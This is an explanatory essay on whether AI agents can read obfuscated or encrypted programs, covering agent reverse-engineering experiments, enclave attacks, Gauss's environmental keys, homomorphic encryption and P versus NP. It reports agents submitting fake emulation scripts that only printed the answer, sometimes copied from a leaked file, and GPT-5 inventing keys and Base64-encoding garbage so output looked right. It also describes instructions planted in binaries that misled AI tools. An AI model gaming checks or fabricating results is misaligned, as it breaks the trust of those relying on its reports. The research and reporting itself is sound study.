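Twenty tests finished, including the one without protection. The agent solved eight of them, but none of the seven heaviest combinations. With double virtualisation, it decoded the outer machine but used most of its budget doing so. Virtualisation cost more to attack than flattening on its own, but flattening with MBA was more effective at the strongest settings. According to Elastic, this is because each virtual-machine handler stays small and easy to analyse, while flattening makes functions enormous.

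Agents that can run code often avoid this work. Salim (2026), writing for the security company Quarkslab, gave Claude agents a series of protected binaries and asked for the text hidden inside. The agents looked for the encrypted data and the routine that decoded it, copied that routine into a script or an emulator, and ran it. Salim writes that "we never caught it defeating a protection", because the agent bypassed each one. In one program, an MBA expression combined an input x with five tables of constants. The agent checked whether the result depended on x, found that it did not, and obtained the hidden text directly.

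This also explains a disagreement about whether AI can unscramble JavaScript, the language of web pages. *AI Agents defeat obfuscated JavaScript in 10 minutes* tested Claude Code on the demonstration files of two obfuscators, one of them a commercial product whose maker had argued that AI could not undo it. The agent recovered clean source from both, in about 10 and 20 minutes. Nine layers of protection had expanded the first file from 13 lines to 1,587. According to the article, the vendor's argument holds for a chatbot that only reads code, but not for an agent that also writes and runs scripts. Both original programs were tiny, so the times may not apply to real websites.

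Salim's agents could extract a secret without being able to explain the code that protected it. This falls short of reading scrambled code "as easily as source", but attackers often want only the secret.

### Code designed to mislead a model

Language models use shortcuts that obfuscators can exploit. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model had to predict the output of a Java method called `binomialCoefficient`. It recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of following the code. Deleting the name removes this shortcut, and a false name might mislead the model.

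Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, studied the failures of three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles. The agents favoured what was familiar from training, trusted what they observed too readily, ran out of context and stuck to plans for too long. *Acoda* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies code and keeps the most successful versions, to produce programs that language models misread.

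Elastic's researchers also used Opus 4.6 to write protections against itself. One design split the password check into 20 pieces and scattered them among 3,000 similar functions. The agent solved the first version in under 12 minutes, because the same instructions selected the next function each time and a single search could extract the whole route. The researchers then varied those instructions and put 91 decoys on the route. This time the agent spent 46 minutes and $8.83, and returned the password still encrypted. Another design hid the check inside a working encryption tool. Opus 4.6 found it in the early versions but not in the seventh, even when the researchers said in the prompt that something was hidden there.

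The researchers doubt that their deceptions would last five minutes against a skilled person with the same tools. They tuned each design against one model that could not run the program, so a newer agent with a debugger might do much better. Evidence on planted instructions is also mixed. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) reports that text hidden in a binary's unused strings misled AI analysis tools, but Elastic's attempts to mislead Opus 4.6 this way all failed.

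Quarkslab's protection checks for debuggers and emulators. Agents repeatedly mistook these checks for spyware and based the rest of their analysis on that error. Some agents also submitted scripts that supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. In one case, the agent had found the answer in a file that the researchers had accidentally left in its workspace.

### Is a higher price enough?

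Salim says that a program containing everything needed to produce its own secrets is "broken by design", and that obfuscation only multiplies the attacker's cost. These increases are small by cryptographic standards. In Elastic's test, virtualisation made the password about 14 times as expensive to recover, an increase a cipher would get from fewer than four extra bits of key. An obfuscator also has no security parameter that its user can raise to guarantee that an attack will take a given amount of work.

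In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard ones, agents mapped the binary's structure but failed to understand what the code did, and a bigger budget or more reasoning rarely helped. This is some evidence that protection can do more than make code expensive to read. A given model may be unable to read some code at any affordable price. But this barrier can disappear with the next model, and even current models don't always face it, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on SRE-Bench with more reasoning.

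Whether a higher price is enough to protect a program depends on how many programs the reader must analyse and what each is worth. Vals AI cites a figure of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. At Elastic's prices, examining them all would cost around $315,000 a day if they were unprotected and $4.4 million if they were virtualised. Defenders don't examine every sample this way, but they would still have to choose which ones to examine if the price rose fourteenfold. For a thief who wants one valuable algorithm, the difference between $0.43 and $6 is irrelevant. If the secret is the same in every copy of a product, one person can pay to extract it and then publish it.

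Sellers of protection say the increase can be far larger. Bear (2026), a product manager at the security company Thales, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected program as on the unprotected one, found no vulnerability and recommended stopping. Thales says the attempt lasted nearly seven hours. The company was testing its own product, and newer models have since overtaken the one it used. Still, a delay of months can be worth paying for if the maker changes the protection with every release.

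AI has made it easier both to scramble code and to analyze it. Agents can analyze many programs in parallel, overnight, for a few dollars each, where a company once had to hire a specialist. Elastic's researchers built their three protections during a one-week project, and they think a motivated person could do it in a long weekend.

Checking the answer has not become easier to the same extent. Salim recommends that a program that detects an emulator keep running and return a plausible wrong result, because a crash would show the attacker where the check is. Someone who has extracted a password can test it by trying it, but someone who wants to know whether a program contains a backdoor has no such test and may still need an expert to confirm what the agent reports.

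## Does it matter where the decryption key is?

Before a processor can run encrypted code in the ordinary way, something has to decrypt it. So whether an AI can read the code depends first on whether it can get the key. Breaking the cipher is rarely the easiest way to read the code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on AES, a widely used cipher, but the attack works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version.

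### Keys that travel with the program

A packed program consists of an encrypted block and a small loader, which decrypts the block into memory and starts it. If the door function came packed, with the same stream cipher as before, the file would contain both of these lines:

```
ciphertext   AB 87 9F 2C 46 AB 62 F1 23 E4 29 95
key bytes    9A 47 1E D3 05 B8 62 F1 2C 70 E9 56
```

The loader combines each pair of bytes with XOR. `AB` and `9A` give `31`, `87` and `47` give `C0`, and the loader continues until it has recovered the original function. A real packer would store a short key and calculate the longer sequence of key bytes from it, but a reader can repeat that calculation. A longer key doesn't help, because the program contains the key and nobody has to guess it. It is often easier to let the program decrypt itself and copy the result from memory.

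Malware writers try to make both methods laborious. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes using GPT-5 on XLoader, a program that steals information and hides its code under several layers of encryption. The outer layer used the stream cipher RC4 twice, with two different 160-bit keys. In about 40 minutes, GPT-5 found the decryption routine in an exported disassembly, read the keys from memory with a debugger, worked out how the program calculated them, and wrote a script that unpacked the file.

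The inner layers were harder. XLoader keeps its important functions encrypted until just before it needs them and encrypts them again soon afterwards, so no single memory copy contains the whole program. Many functions have their own key, which the program assembles from numbers scattered through the code. GPT-5 reimplemented the cipher and decrypted individual functions, but could not write a general method for finding one of the scattered numbers, and Bukhteyev had to correct the script by hand. GPT-5 also missed a second encryption scheme until the prompt pointed to functions that the first scheme did not account for. Some decrypted functions contained keys to others. Four passes with three decryptors made 101 functions readable.

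GPT-5 sometimes made up keys when it could not find them. Once, when a wrong key produced garbage instead of text, it applied Base64, an encoding that makes any bytes printable, so that the output looked right. Bukhteyev banned such tricks and required evidence from the file for every number. An agent can usually detect a wrong key easily by checking its own work, because the decrypted bytes don't form sensible instructions or contain the expected markers.

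GPT-5 is also well behind late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra, which the protections in SRE-Bench barely slowed. Malware analysts now use AI on unfamiliar packers too. *Building a last-resort unpacker with AI* (Álvarez and Středa, 2026) explores recovering programs from packers that existing tools do not support.

White-box cryptography is a more ambitious attempt to ship a key safely by building it into the decryption code, so that someone who can inspect and run the code still cannot extract the key. Video services have a use for this because their apps must decrypt films on the customer's device.

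The usual method is to merge the key into lookup tables. Suppose one step of a cipher combines an input byte x with a key byte k by XOR, and then looks up the result in a public table S. The designer can calculate a new table in advance:

T[x] = S[x XOR k]

The program now uses T, and k appears nowhere in it. But T[0] equals S[k], and in AES no two entries of S are the same, so a reader can find k from a single entry of T. Designers therefore scramble each table's output with a secret rearrangement, which the next table undoes.

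Stanley Chow and colleagues published a design of this kind for AES in 2002. Two years later, Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed how to extract its key in about 2^30 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) refers to a "graveyard of failed attempts" at white-box cryptography.

Even a design that kept anyone from extracting the key would do little to hide a program. An attacker could copy the whole decryption routine and use it without learning the key, as Salim's agents did with the protected binaries at Quarkslab. And if the routine decrypts machine code, the decrypted code still has to be in memory when the processor runs it.

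### Keys inside protected hardware

Chip makers try to solve that last problem with enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, which are areas that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer. Code and data are readable inside the chip, but the chip encrypts them before writing them to memory, so even someone who controls the operating system should see only ciphertext. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

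With attestation, a customer can send a secret program to someone else's computer. The program arrives encrypted, and the customer's server sends the decryption key over a secure connection only after the enclave proves with a signature that it is genuine. Even an AI that controlled the rest of the computer and read machine code very well would need a flaw in the enclave to get the decrypted code.

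Researchers found a serious vulnerability in 2025, though exploiting it takes physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three attacks in which someone attaches a small device to the computer's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to newer servers with DDR5.

TEE.fail exploits the fact that these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who knows what the enclave wrote can recognise it when it appears again, and gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used such a dictionary to follow an enclave's calculations while it signed a message, and recovered the signing key. An earlier generation of enclaves on PCs did not have this weakness, which Intel introduced when it changed the encryption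 to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

The attacker also has to control the operating system, but the equipment is cheap. Chuang and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000.

The stolen signing key does more damage than a glimpse of one program would, because its holder can sign false attestations that make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. A customer who trusts the signature would then send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker can read everything. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on real systems by running unprotected software that passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks. The signing key came from a fully updated Intel machine, and Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in current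 chips.

Intel and AMD regard these attacks as out of scope because they expect the data centre to guard its own hardware. That expectation is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but not for some blockchain networks, which let strangers join with their own machines and rely on the enclave so that nobody has to trust the operator. According to Chuang and colleagues, several of these networks are introducing location checks or accepting only processors from an approved list.

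A capable AI could help to plan such an attack, and might find flaws in enclave software that can be exploited without physical access. But the attack through the memory requires someone to attach a device to the right machine. The AI's ability to read code matters only after that attack succeeds, and reading the hidden program is then the same task as reading any other binary.

### Keys made from the surroundings

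A program can also leave out its key and calculate it from specific data in the environment where it runs. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed this for programs that move between computers whose owners might inspect the code. In one version, the program carries ciphertext and a stored value M. It takes an observation N, such as a line from a web page or the name of a computer, and applies a hash function H twice. If H(H(N)) equals M, H(N) is the key.

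Someone who examines this program can see what kind of observation it needs but, as with a hashed password, cannot work backwards from M to N or to the key. The program itself is also "clueless" because it cannot derive the key until it finds the right data.

Riordan and Schneier describe an inventor who wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm without revealing the idea to the database's owner. The inventor's program hashes every five-word sequence in the database and compares the result with a stored hash. If "smoke detector with snooze alarm" appears, the program uses the phrase to decrypt an instruction to report the match. The owner can inspect the program but can learn the idea only by testing a phrase that already describes it.

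The scheme is weak when N is easy to guess. If N is the name of one of a million known computers, an attacker can try them all, so the encryption is only as strong as a 20-bit key, however long H(N) is. Riordan and Schneier suggest requiring several observations at once. A program inside a company with 1,000 computers can search the roughly one billion ordered sets of three names, while an outsider who has to choose from 100 million names faces about 10^24 sets. Anyone who has both the program and the right surroundings can let it decrypt itself.

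Malware authors have used this idea with varying care. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists ROKRAT, which needs a particular computer name to decrypt important text. It also lists PowerPunch, which makes a key from the serial number Windows gives a disk volume. That number has only 32 bits, so a defender who has the encrypted code can try all four billion possibilities on an ordinary PC.

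The designers of Gauss were more careful. Kaspersky Lab discovered this espionage program in 2012 and recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. Gauss contains an encrypted section, the payload, that it can decrypt only on a computer with the right folders. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Kaspersky's research site, describes the procedure:

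1. Gauss lists the folders where Windows looks for programs. It adds any entry in the Program Files folder whose name starts with a character that comes after "z" in the Unicode standard, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~".
2. It joins these names in pairs and adds a fixed string of random bytes, called a salt, to each pair.
3. It applies the hash function MD5 to the result about 10,000 times, and compares the outcome with a stored value.
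4. If they match, it repeats the hashing on the same pair with a different salt, and makes the decryption key from the result.

The repeated hashing takes only a moment on the intended target, which has few pairs to test, but it makes every guess require 10,000 times as much computation for an outsider. The second salt means that the stored value doesn't reveal the key. Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. If there were a million plausible names for each half of the pair, they would have had a trillion combinations to test.

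The payload could be important, since Securelist noted that its largest encrypted part had room for code like that of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. At the end of 2012, Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reported that Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password-recovery tool, had released a free program for testing guesses at the key on graphics cards. In *What ever happened with Gauss?*, posted on that tool's forum in April 2020, abc882 (2020) asked whether anyone had succeeded, perhaps without announcing it. The thread shows no reply. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported decrypting the payload, although someone may have done so privately.

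Analysts already understood Gauss's decryption procedure completely in 2012, so an AI that could read the code better would add nothing. An AI might be better at guessing, since a model that knows which Arabic or Hebrew software was in use around 2011 could try the likely names first. This would be better than a blind search, but the guess has to match both names exactly, and a nearly correct pair gives no sign that it is close.

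A designer can go further by nesting one layer of this encryption inside another. Quarkslab's *Bradley, Hash and Decrypt, Gauss* describes a virus called Bradley in which each part, once decrypted, calculates the key for the next. An analyst who guesses the first trigger still can't read the rest. Gauss seems to decrypt all its parts at about the same time, so one correct pair would probably decrypt them all.

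### Keys that never reach the machine

In all these designs, a processor eventually runs the decrypted program. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids this by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the owner of the key can read it.

A simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks random whole numbers r and q, with r small, and calculates

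c = m + 2r + pq

The bit 1 becomes 714 when r = 3 and q = 7, and 510 when r = 2 and q = 5. To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and takes the remainder, m + 2r, which is odd if m was 1 and even if m was 0.

A computer that doesn't know p can add these numbers and get 1,224. The owner divides by 101 and finds the remainder 12, which is even and so stands for 0, the value of 1 XOR 1. The computer can also multiply the numbers and get 364,140. This time the owner finds the remainder 35, which is odd and so stands for 1, the value of 1 AND 1. Adding ciphertexts therefore performs XOR on the hidden bits, and multiplying them performs AND. Together with the constant 1, these two operations are enough to build a circuit for any calculation of fixed size.

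This works only while the remainders stay small, and multiplication makes them grow. If the computer multiplies 364,140 by 510 again, the hidden remainder becomes 35 × 5 = 175. Because that is more than 101, the owner will see 175 − 101 = 74 and wrongly read the bit as 0. In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way to deal with this growth, called bootstrapping. The computer receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with a smaller error. Real schemes use enormous numbers or long lists of them, and most rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations to which someone has added small errors. Computing with these schemes is far slower than ordinary computation.

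Ordinary FHE hides the data but leaves the code readable, so whoever runs the computer can see which operations it performs on the ciphertexts. If a server checks an encrypted PIN against the door function, its operator can't see what the visitor typed but can read the number 4931 in the program.

To hide the code as well, the owner can turn it into data. A universal circuit U takes the description of a program P and an input x, and calculates what P would do:

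U(P, x) = P(x)

For a gate with two input bits, the description can be a list of four bits, the answers for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. AND is 0001 and XOR is 0110. The universal circuit uses the inputs to select one of the four answers. If the owner encrypts the list, the computer performs the same steps for either gate and cannot determine which one it calculated. A full universal circuit repeats this for many gates and uses encrypted switches to hide how they are connected. It resembles the interpreter of a virtualised program, except that the instructions stay encrypted while it carries them out.

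The computer needs the size of U, which still reveals upper limits on the program's size and running time. It cannot detect which branch the program takes or when a loop finishes early, so the circuit has to do the work for every branch and for the longest permitted loop.

This hides a program very well from the machine that runs it, but the machine can't use the program's output without outside help. Suppose a rented server runs the hidden door function. It produces an encrypted 0 or 1, which it can't use to control the door. The owner's key would decrypt that output, but it would also decrypt the program, so the owner has to decrypt the output somewhere else and send the lock a signal. If the server's operator can submit encrypted guesses and watch the door, the operator has black-box access and can find the PIN by trial and error.

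A cryptographically obfuscated program works without such help. As *Obfuscation* explains, anyone can run it on readable inputs and get readable outputs, while its internal workings stay hidden. It could run inside the lock with no connection to its owner. This is much harder to achieve than FHE, because the same file has to let its holder read the answers but nothing else.

The table assumes that the cipher itself is sound and that the owner has not leaked the key.

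| Where the key is | What an attacker needs | What a very capable reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| In the program (packing, white-box cryptography) | A copy of the program | Usually the whole program, as readable as any other binary |
| In an enclave | Access to the hardware, or a flaw in the enclave | Nothing from the ciphertext except its size; the whole program if the enclave fails |
| In the surroundings (Gauss) | The intended computer, or an exact guess | A full account of how the decryption works, and better guesses |
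| With the owner only (FHE with a universal circuit) | The owner's key | Limits on the program's size and running time |

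## Is there code that no amount of intelligence could read?

If the owner keeps the key away from the machine, an attacker has only the ciphertext. Even a very intelligent reader might fail to read the program, for one of several reasons. Logic rules out a general method for answering some questions about programs. A ciphertext may also lack the information needed to identify the program. Nearly all encryption in use does leave that information in the ciphertext, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to extract it.

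### Questions that no program can always answer

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. To see why no program can do this every time, suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that is always right. That person could then write, roughly in C:

```c
void contrary(program p) {
    if (halts(p, p)) while (1) { }
}
```

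This program uses `halts` to test whether p stops when given its own code as input. If so, `contrary` runs forever, and if not, it stops. When `contrary` runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts, so nobody can write a `halts` function that is always correct. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing, an attribution that *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines. An AI that runs on a computer is itself a program, so the proof applies to it too, however intelligent it is.

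Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is whether any PIN opens the staff door. Given any program q and input x, we can write a door program that first runs q on x, ignores the result, and then compares the PIN with 4931. The PIN 4931 opens this door if q stops on x, and otherwise no PIN does. A checker that was right about every door program would therefore solve the halting problem.

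In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction, replacing "opens the door" with "harms humans". They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They also pointed out that many individual programs are still predictable despite the halting result.

These limits apply equally to hidden and open code. A compiler turns source code into machine code automatically, so a perfect checker for machine code would also work on source code once it was compiled. Anyone can also wrap a binary in a source program that imitates the processor, so a perfect checker for source code would work on binaries too. No such checker exists for either form.

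The undecidability theorems are also of little help to an obfuscator. To hide junk code behind a condition that never holds, the obfuscator has to know that it never holds. It therefore needs questions that it can answer and the reader can't, but the halting theorem guarantees only that any given method fails on some questions.

Real computers also have limited memory. A program with 100 bytes of memory and no further input has at most 2^800 possible states, or about 7 × 10^240. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. So a general method can answer the question on a real machine, but it takes far too long.

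### A cipher that leaves nothing to work out

The one-time pad combines a program with its key by XOR, as the stream cipher did with the door function. The difference is that the key is completely random, as long as the program, and never used again. Here is the earlier ciphertext with three possible keys:

```
ciphertext  AB 87 9F 2C 46 AB 62 F1 23 E4 29 95

key 1       9A 47 1E D3 05 B8 62 F1 2C 70 E9 56   opens for 4931
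key 2       9A 47 1E D3 94 AF 62 F1 2C 70 E9 56   opens for 1234
key 3       13 86 9F 2C 46 68 F2 61 B3 74 B9 05   opens for everyone
```

All three keys give working x86-64 code. In fact, for every string of twelve bytes there is exactly one key that turns this ciphertext into it, and all 2^96 keys were equally likely. Every program therefore had the same chance of producing this ciphertext, and so

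P(program | ciphertext) = P(program)

A reader who has seen the ciphertext should consider each twelve-byte program exactly as likely as before. A computer of unlimited power could try every key, but it would only produce a list of all possible twelve-byte strings. An AI might still guess the PIN from the owner's birthday, but it could do that just as well without the ciphertext.

So there is code that no intelligence could read, but the method is awkward. A one-gigabyte program needs a one-gigabyte key, which the owner must deliver in secret, and the key has to be on the machine before the program can run there. Using a pad twice is also dangerous. If someone encrypts two programs with the same pad, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the programs. A reader who recognises part of one program, such as a standard library routine, can then immediately work out the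 corresponding part of the other.

### Faster searching and better methods

Most real encryption uses a short key for a long message, so it lacks the one-time pad's guarantee. A reader could in principle try every key. But at 10^18 trials a second, trying all 2^128 possible 128-bit keys would take eleven trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A million AIs that each searched a million times faster would need only eleven years, but the owner could switch to a 256-bit key, which takes very little extra computation and makes the search 2^128 times as long.

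A better method can break some encryption that faster guessing can't. Suppose a designer encrypts a program twice, with two different 64-bit keys. There are again 2^128 combinations, as many as for a single 128-bit key, but an attacker may not have to try them all. Many files begin with a standard header, so the attacker often knows the first few bytes of the original. The attacker encrypts those bytes with every possible first key and stores the 2^64 results, then decrypts the start of the ciphertext with every possible second key and looks for a match among the stored results.

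This takes about 2 × 2^64 steps, or 37 seconds at the same speed instead of eleven trillion years, though it also needs around 300 million terabytes of storage. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this attack in 1977. They found it by noticing that an attacker can search for the two keys separately, and it didn't require a faster computer. A more intelligent reader might notice something similar about a cipher that people consider safe.

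### Easy to check, hard to find

To rule out all such shortcuts, a designer needs a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random n-bit input x and publishes f(x). The function f is hard to reverse if every efficient method's chance of finding an input that gives the same result eventually falls below 1/n^c, for every fixed c, as n grows.

A secure cipher that encrypts long messages with a short key gives a one-way function f, where x is the key and f(x) is the encryption of some known text. Reversing f means finding a key that fits. Theorists have also proved that anyone with a one-way function can build such a cipher from it. These ciphers are therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do.

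Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the possibilities.

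Finding a key is a problem of this kind, because anyone can check a key by decrypting with it. If P equals NP, a reader can recover the key one bit at a time. "Is there a key starting with 0 that fits this ciphertext?" is a question in NP, so an efficient method would answer it. The answer gives the first bit, and 128 such questions give the whole of a 128-bit key. More generally, P = NP would make every easily calculated function easy to reverse (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*). A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. AES has fixed key sizes, so a proof of its security would have to give the number of steps needed to break it, rather than how fast that number grows with key size, and nobody has such a proof either.

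A proof that P equals NP might not break anything in practice. If a method took n^19 steps to find an n-bit key, a 128-bit key would take 128^19 = 2^133 steps, more than trying all 2^128 keys. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that almost all cryptography would become theoretically breakable, "though not necessarily broken in practice". A proof that P and NP differ would not show that any cipher is safe, because the hard cases might be so rare that a randomly chosen key would almost never produce one.

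In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow explains that hardness is difficult to prove because the proof must rule out every efficient method, including methods that look nothing like a search. One reader objected that the halting proof also rules out infinitely many methods and is quite simple. Another replied that the halting proof is simpler because it doesn't involve a time limit.

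Even with a time limit, the argument behind `contrary` proves that deciding whether a program of length n stops within 2^n steps takes about 2^n steps in the worst case. So some problems have no shortcut. But the argument doesn't carry over to problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as finding a key. Theorists showed in 1975 that proofs that treat programs only as things to run and contradict cannot settle P versus NP.

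Another barrier dates from 1994 and concerns the most common way of proving that a task needs a large circuit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) explains that using this method to prove that P and NP differ would also break pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short key into a long random-looking one. The same proof would defeat the ciphers that people hoped to prove secure.

### Five possible worlds

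These questions are open, so *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds we might live in. It compares them by extending the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who answered at once when his teacher asked the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. In this version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show to the class. Someone who hides a program from a superhuman AI is in Grouse's position. In the table, "public-key encryption" means that two strangers can agree on a secret while everyone listens.

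| World | What is true there | What a reader could do with hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Find any short key, and simplify scrambled code |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding one is itself too hard | Find nearly every short key, but perhaps fail to simplify some scrambled code |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not together with their answers | Find nearly every short key, but fail on some puzzles that the author can't solve either |
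| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Nothing, if the owner and the user shared a key in advance |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Nothing, even after overhearing the owner and the user agree on a key |

The last two rows assume a well-designed cipher, an attacker with limited computing power and a program that nobody has decrypted yet. The one-time pad works in all five worlds.

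In Algorithmica, a reader could also defeat ordinary obfuscation. Impagliazzo describes how the reader could get an efficient test of whether two circuits always agree, then use it to find the smallest circuit that agrees with the original. A scrambled expression with 3,070 operations would shrink to the simple addition it came from. In Heuristica this might fail, because the method works on typical circuits, and the ones people care about may not be typical.

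Pessiland is the worst world for Grouse, who can set problems that Gauss can't solve but can't solve them himself. A cipher, like the obfuscator's false condition, needs a problem whose author knows the answer. In Minicrypt, one-way functions make this possible, because Grouse can choose x first and then publish f(x). In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree in front of the class on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

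Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but admitted that trust in the hardness of factoring was "based on our ignorance of any good method". More than thirty years later, nobody has ruled out any of his five worlds.

### Are there shortcuts left to find?

That ignorance is now weaker evidence than it used to be. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception in the theory of prime numbers, do not exist. Specialists had failed to prove this for decades, yet 凤凰网 reports that the original proof was only eight pages long and that the mathematician Ben Green cut it to five. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, said that many unsolved problems turn out to be obvious relative to AI. If people could overlook a five-page proof for so long, they could also have overlooked a fast way to break a cipher. AI has already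 found shortcuts for other problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that some new algorithms will break encryption now in use.

But intelligence can't find a shortcut that doesn't exist, and AI has also proved that some don't. Aaronson reports in the same post that OpenAI proved in November that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, and that no method can use fewer. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) also describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP and VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P and NP, are different. These proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. Neither result is directly about ciphers, but they show that people were too pessimistic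 about proving that problems are hard, as well as about finding shortcuts.

Stanford's Jared Duker Lichtman, whom 凤凰网 also quotes, took the five-page proof as a strong hint that P and NP differ, because it was hard to find but is easy to check. The proof seems a good illustration of that difference but poor evidence for it, since the AI did find the proof, and P versus NP concerns how difficulty grows with size, while a single proof has only one size.

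A better argument for the defenders is that they can choose their problems after seeing which ones survive. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because cryptographers are considering many new standards. Unless every hard problem is broken, or the real world is Minicrypt, Green expects the surviving problems to deserve more confidence than before.

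Experts still mostly expect P and NP to differ. Aaronson's confidence in this fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, then rose to 96% after the VP and VNP result. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the refutation leaves P versus NP open. Aaronson now feels a proof is "not far", while Fortnow, of the Computational Complexity blog, doesn't expect one within a lifetime, from people or machines.

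For someone protecting an encrypted program, 96% is too optimistic. The program is safe only if one-way functions exist, its cipher behaves like one, and the key is long enough to withstand the best attack anyone will find. An AI would also need to discover a practical shortcut only once. After that, anyone with the method and enough computing power could use it without being especially intelligent.

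## Can a program be hidden completely from whoever runs it?

Encryption can protect a program in storage, but many programs have to run on someone else's computer and produce readable output. Whoever runs such a program always has black-box access to it, meaning they can choose inputs and see the outputs. At best, an obfuscator could ensure that the code reveals nothing more than this access does. Cryptographers call this ideal virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation.

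Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives two extreme examples. If a program prints your credit card number whenever someone enters 0, no obfuscation can hide the number, because the obfuscated program must still print it. If the number appears only in a comment, obfuscation should remove it. A more useful program would contain the key to Barak's email but decrypt only messages about one urgent project. With virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, Barak could leave this program with a colleague while on vacation, and the colleague could read those messages but not extract the key.

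The hope of hiding a program from whoever runs it is as old as public-key encryption. In the 1976 paper that proposed it, Diffie and Hellman suggested building public-key encryption with a "one-way compiler", which would turn a readable program into incomprehensible machine code.

### What the definition demands

To make "reveals nothing more" precise, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, compare an attacker A with a simulator S. The attacker has the obfuscated program O(P). The simulator knows only the size of the original program P and can query P without seeing its code. Each answers a yes-or-no question about P, such as whether the PIN is even. O is a VBB obfuscator if, for every efficient attacker, there is an efficient simulator that says yes almost exactly as often:

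| Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S^P(size of P) = yes] | ≤ a negligible amount

S^P means that S has black-box access to P. "Negligible" means that, for every constant c, the quantity is below 1/n^c once n is large enough, as in the definition of a one-way function, except that n is now the program's size. The obfuscated program must also compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower.

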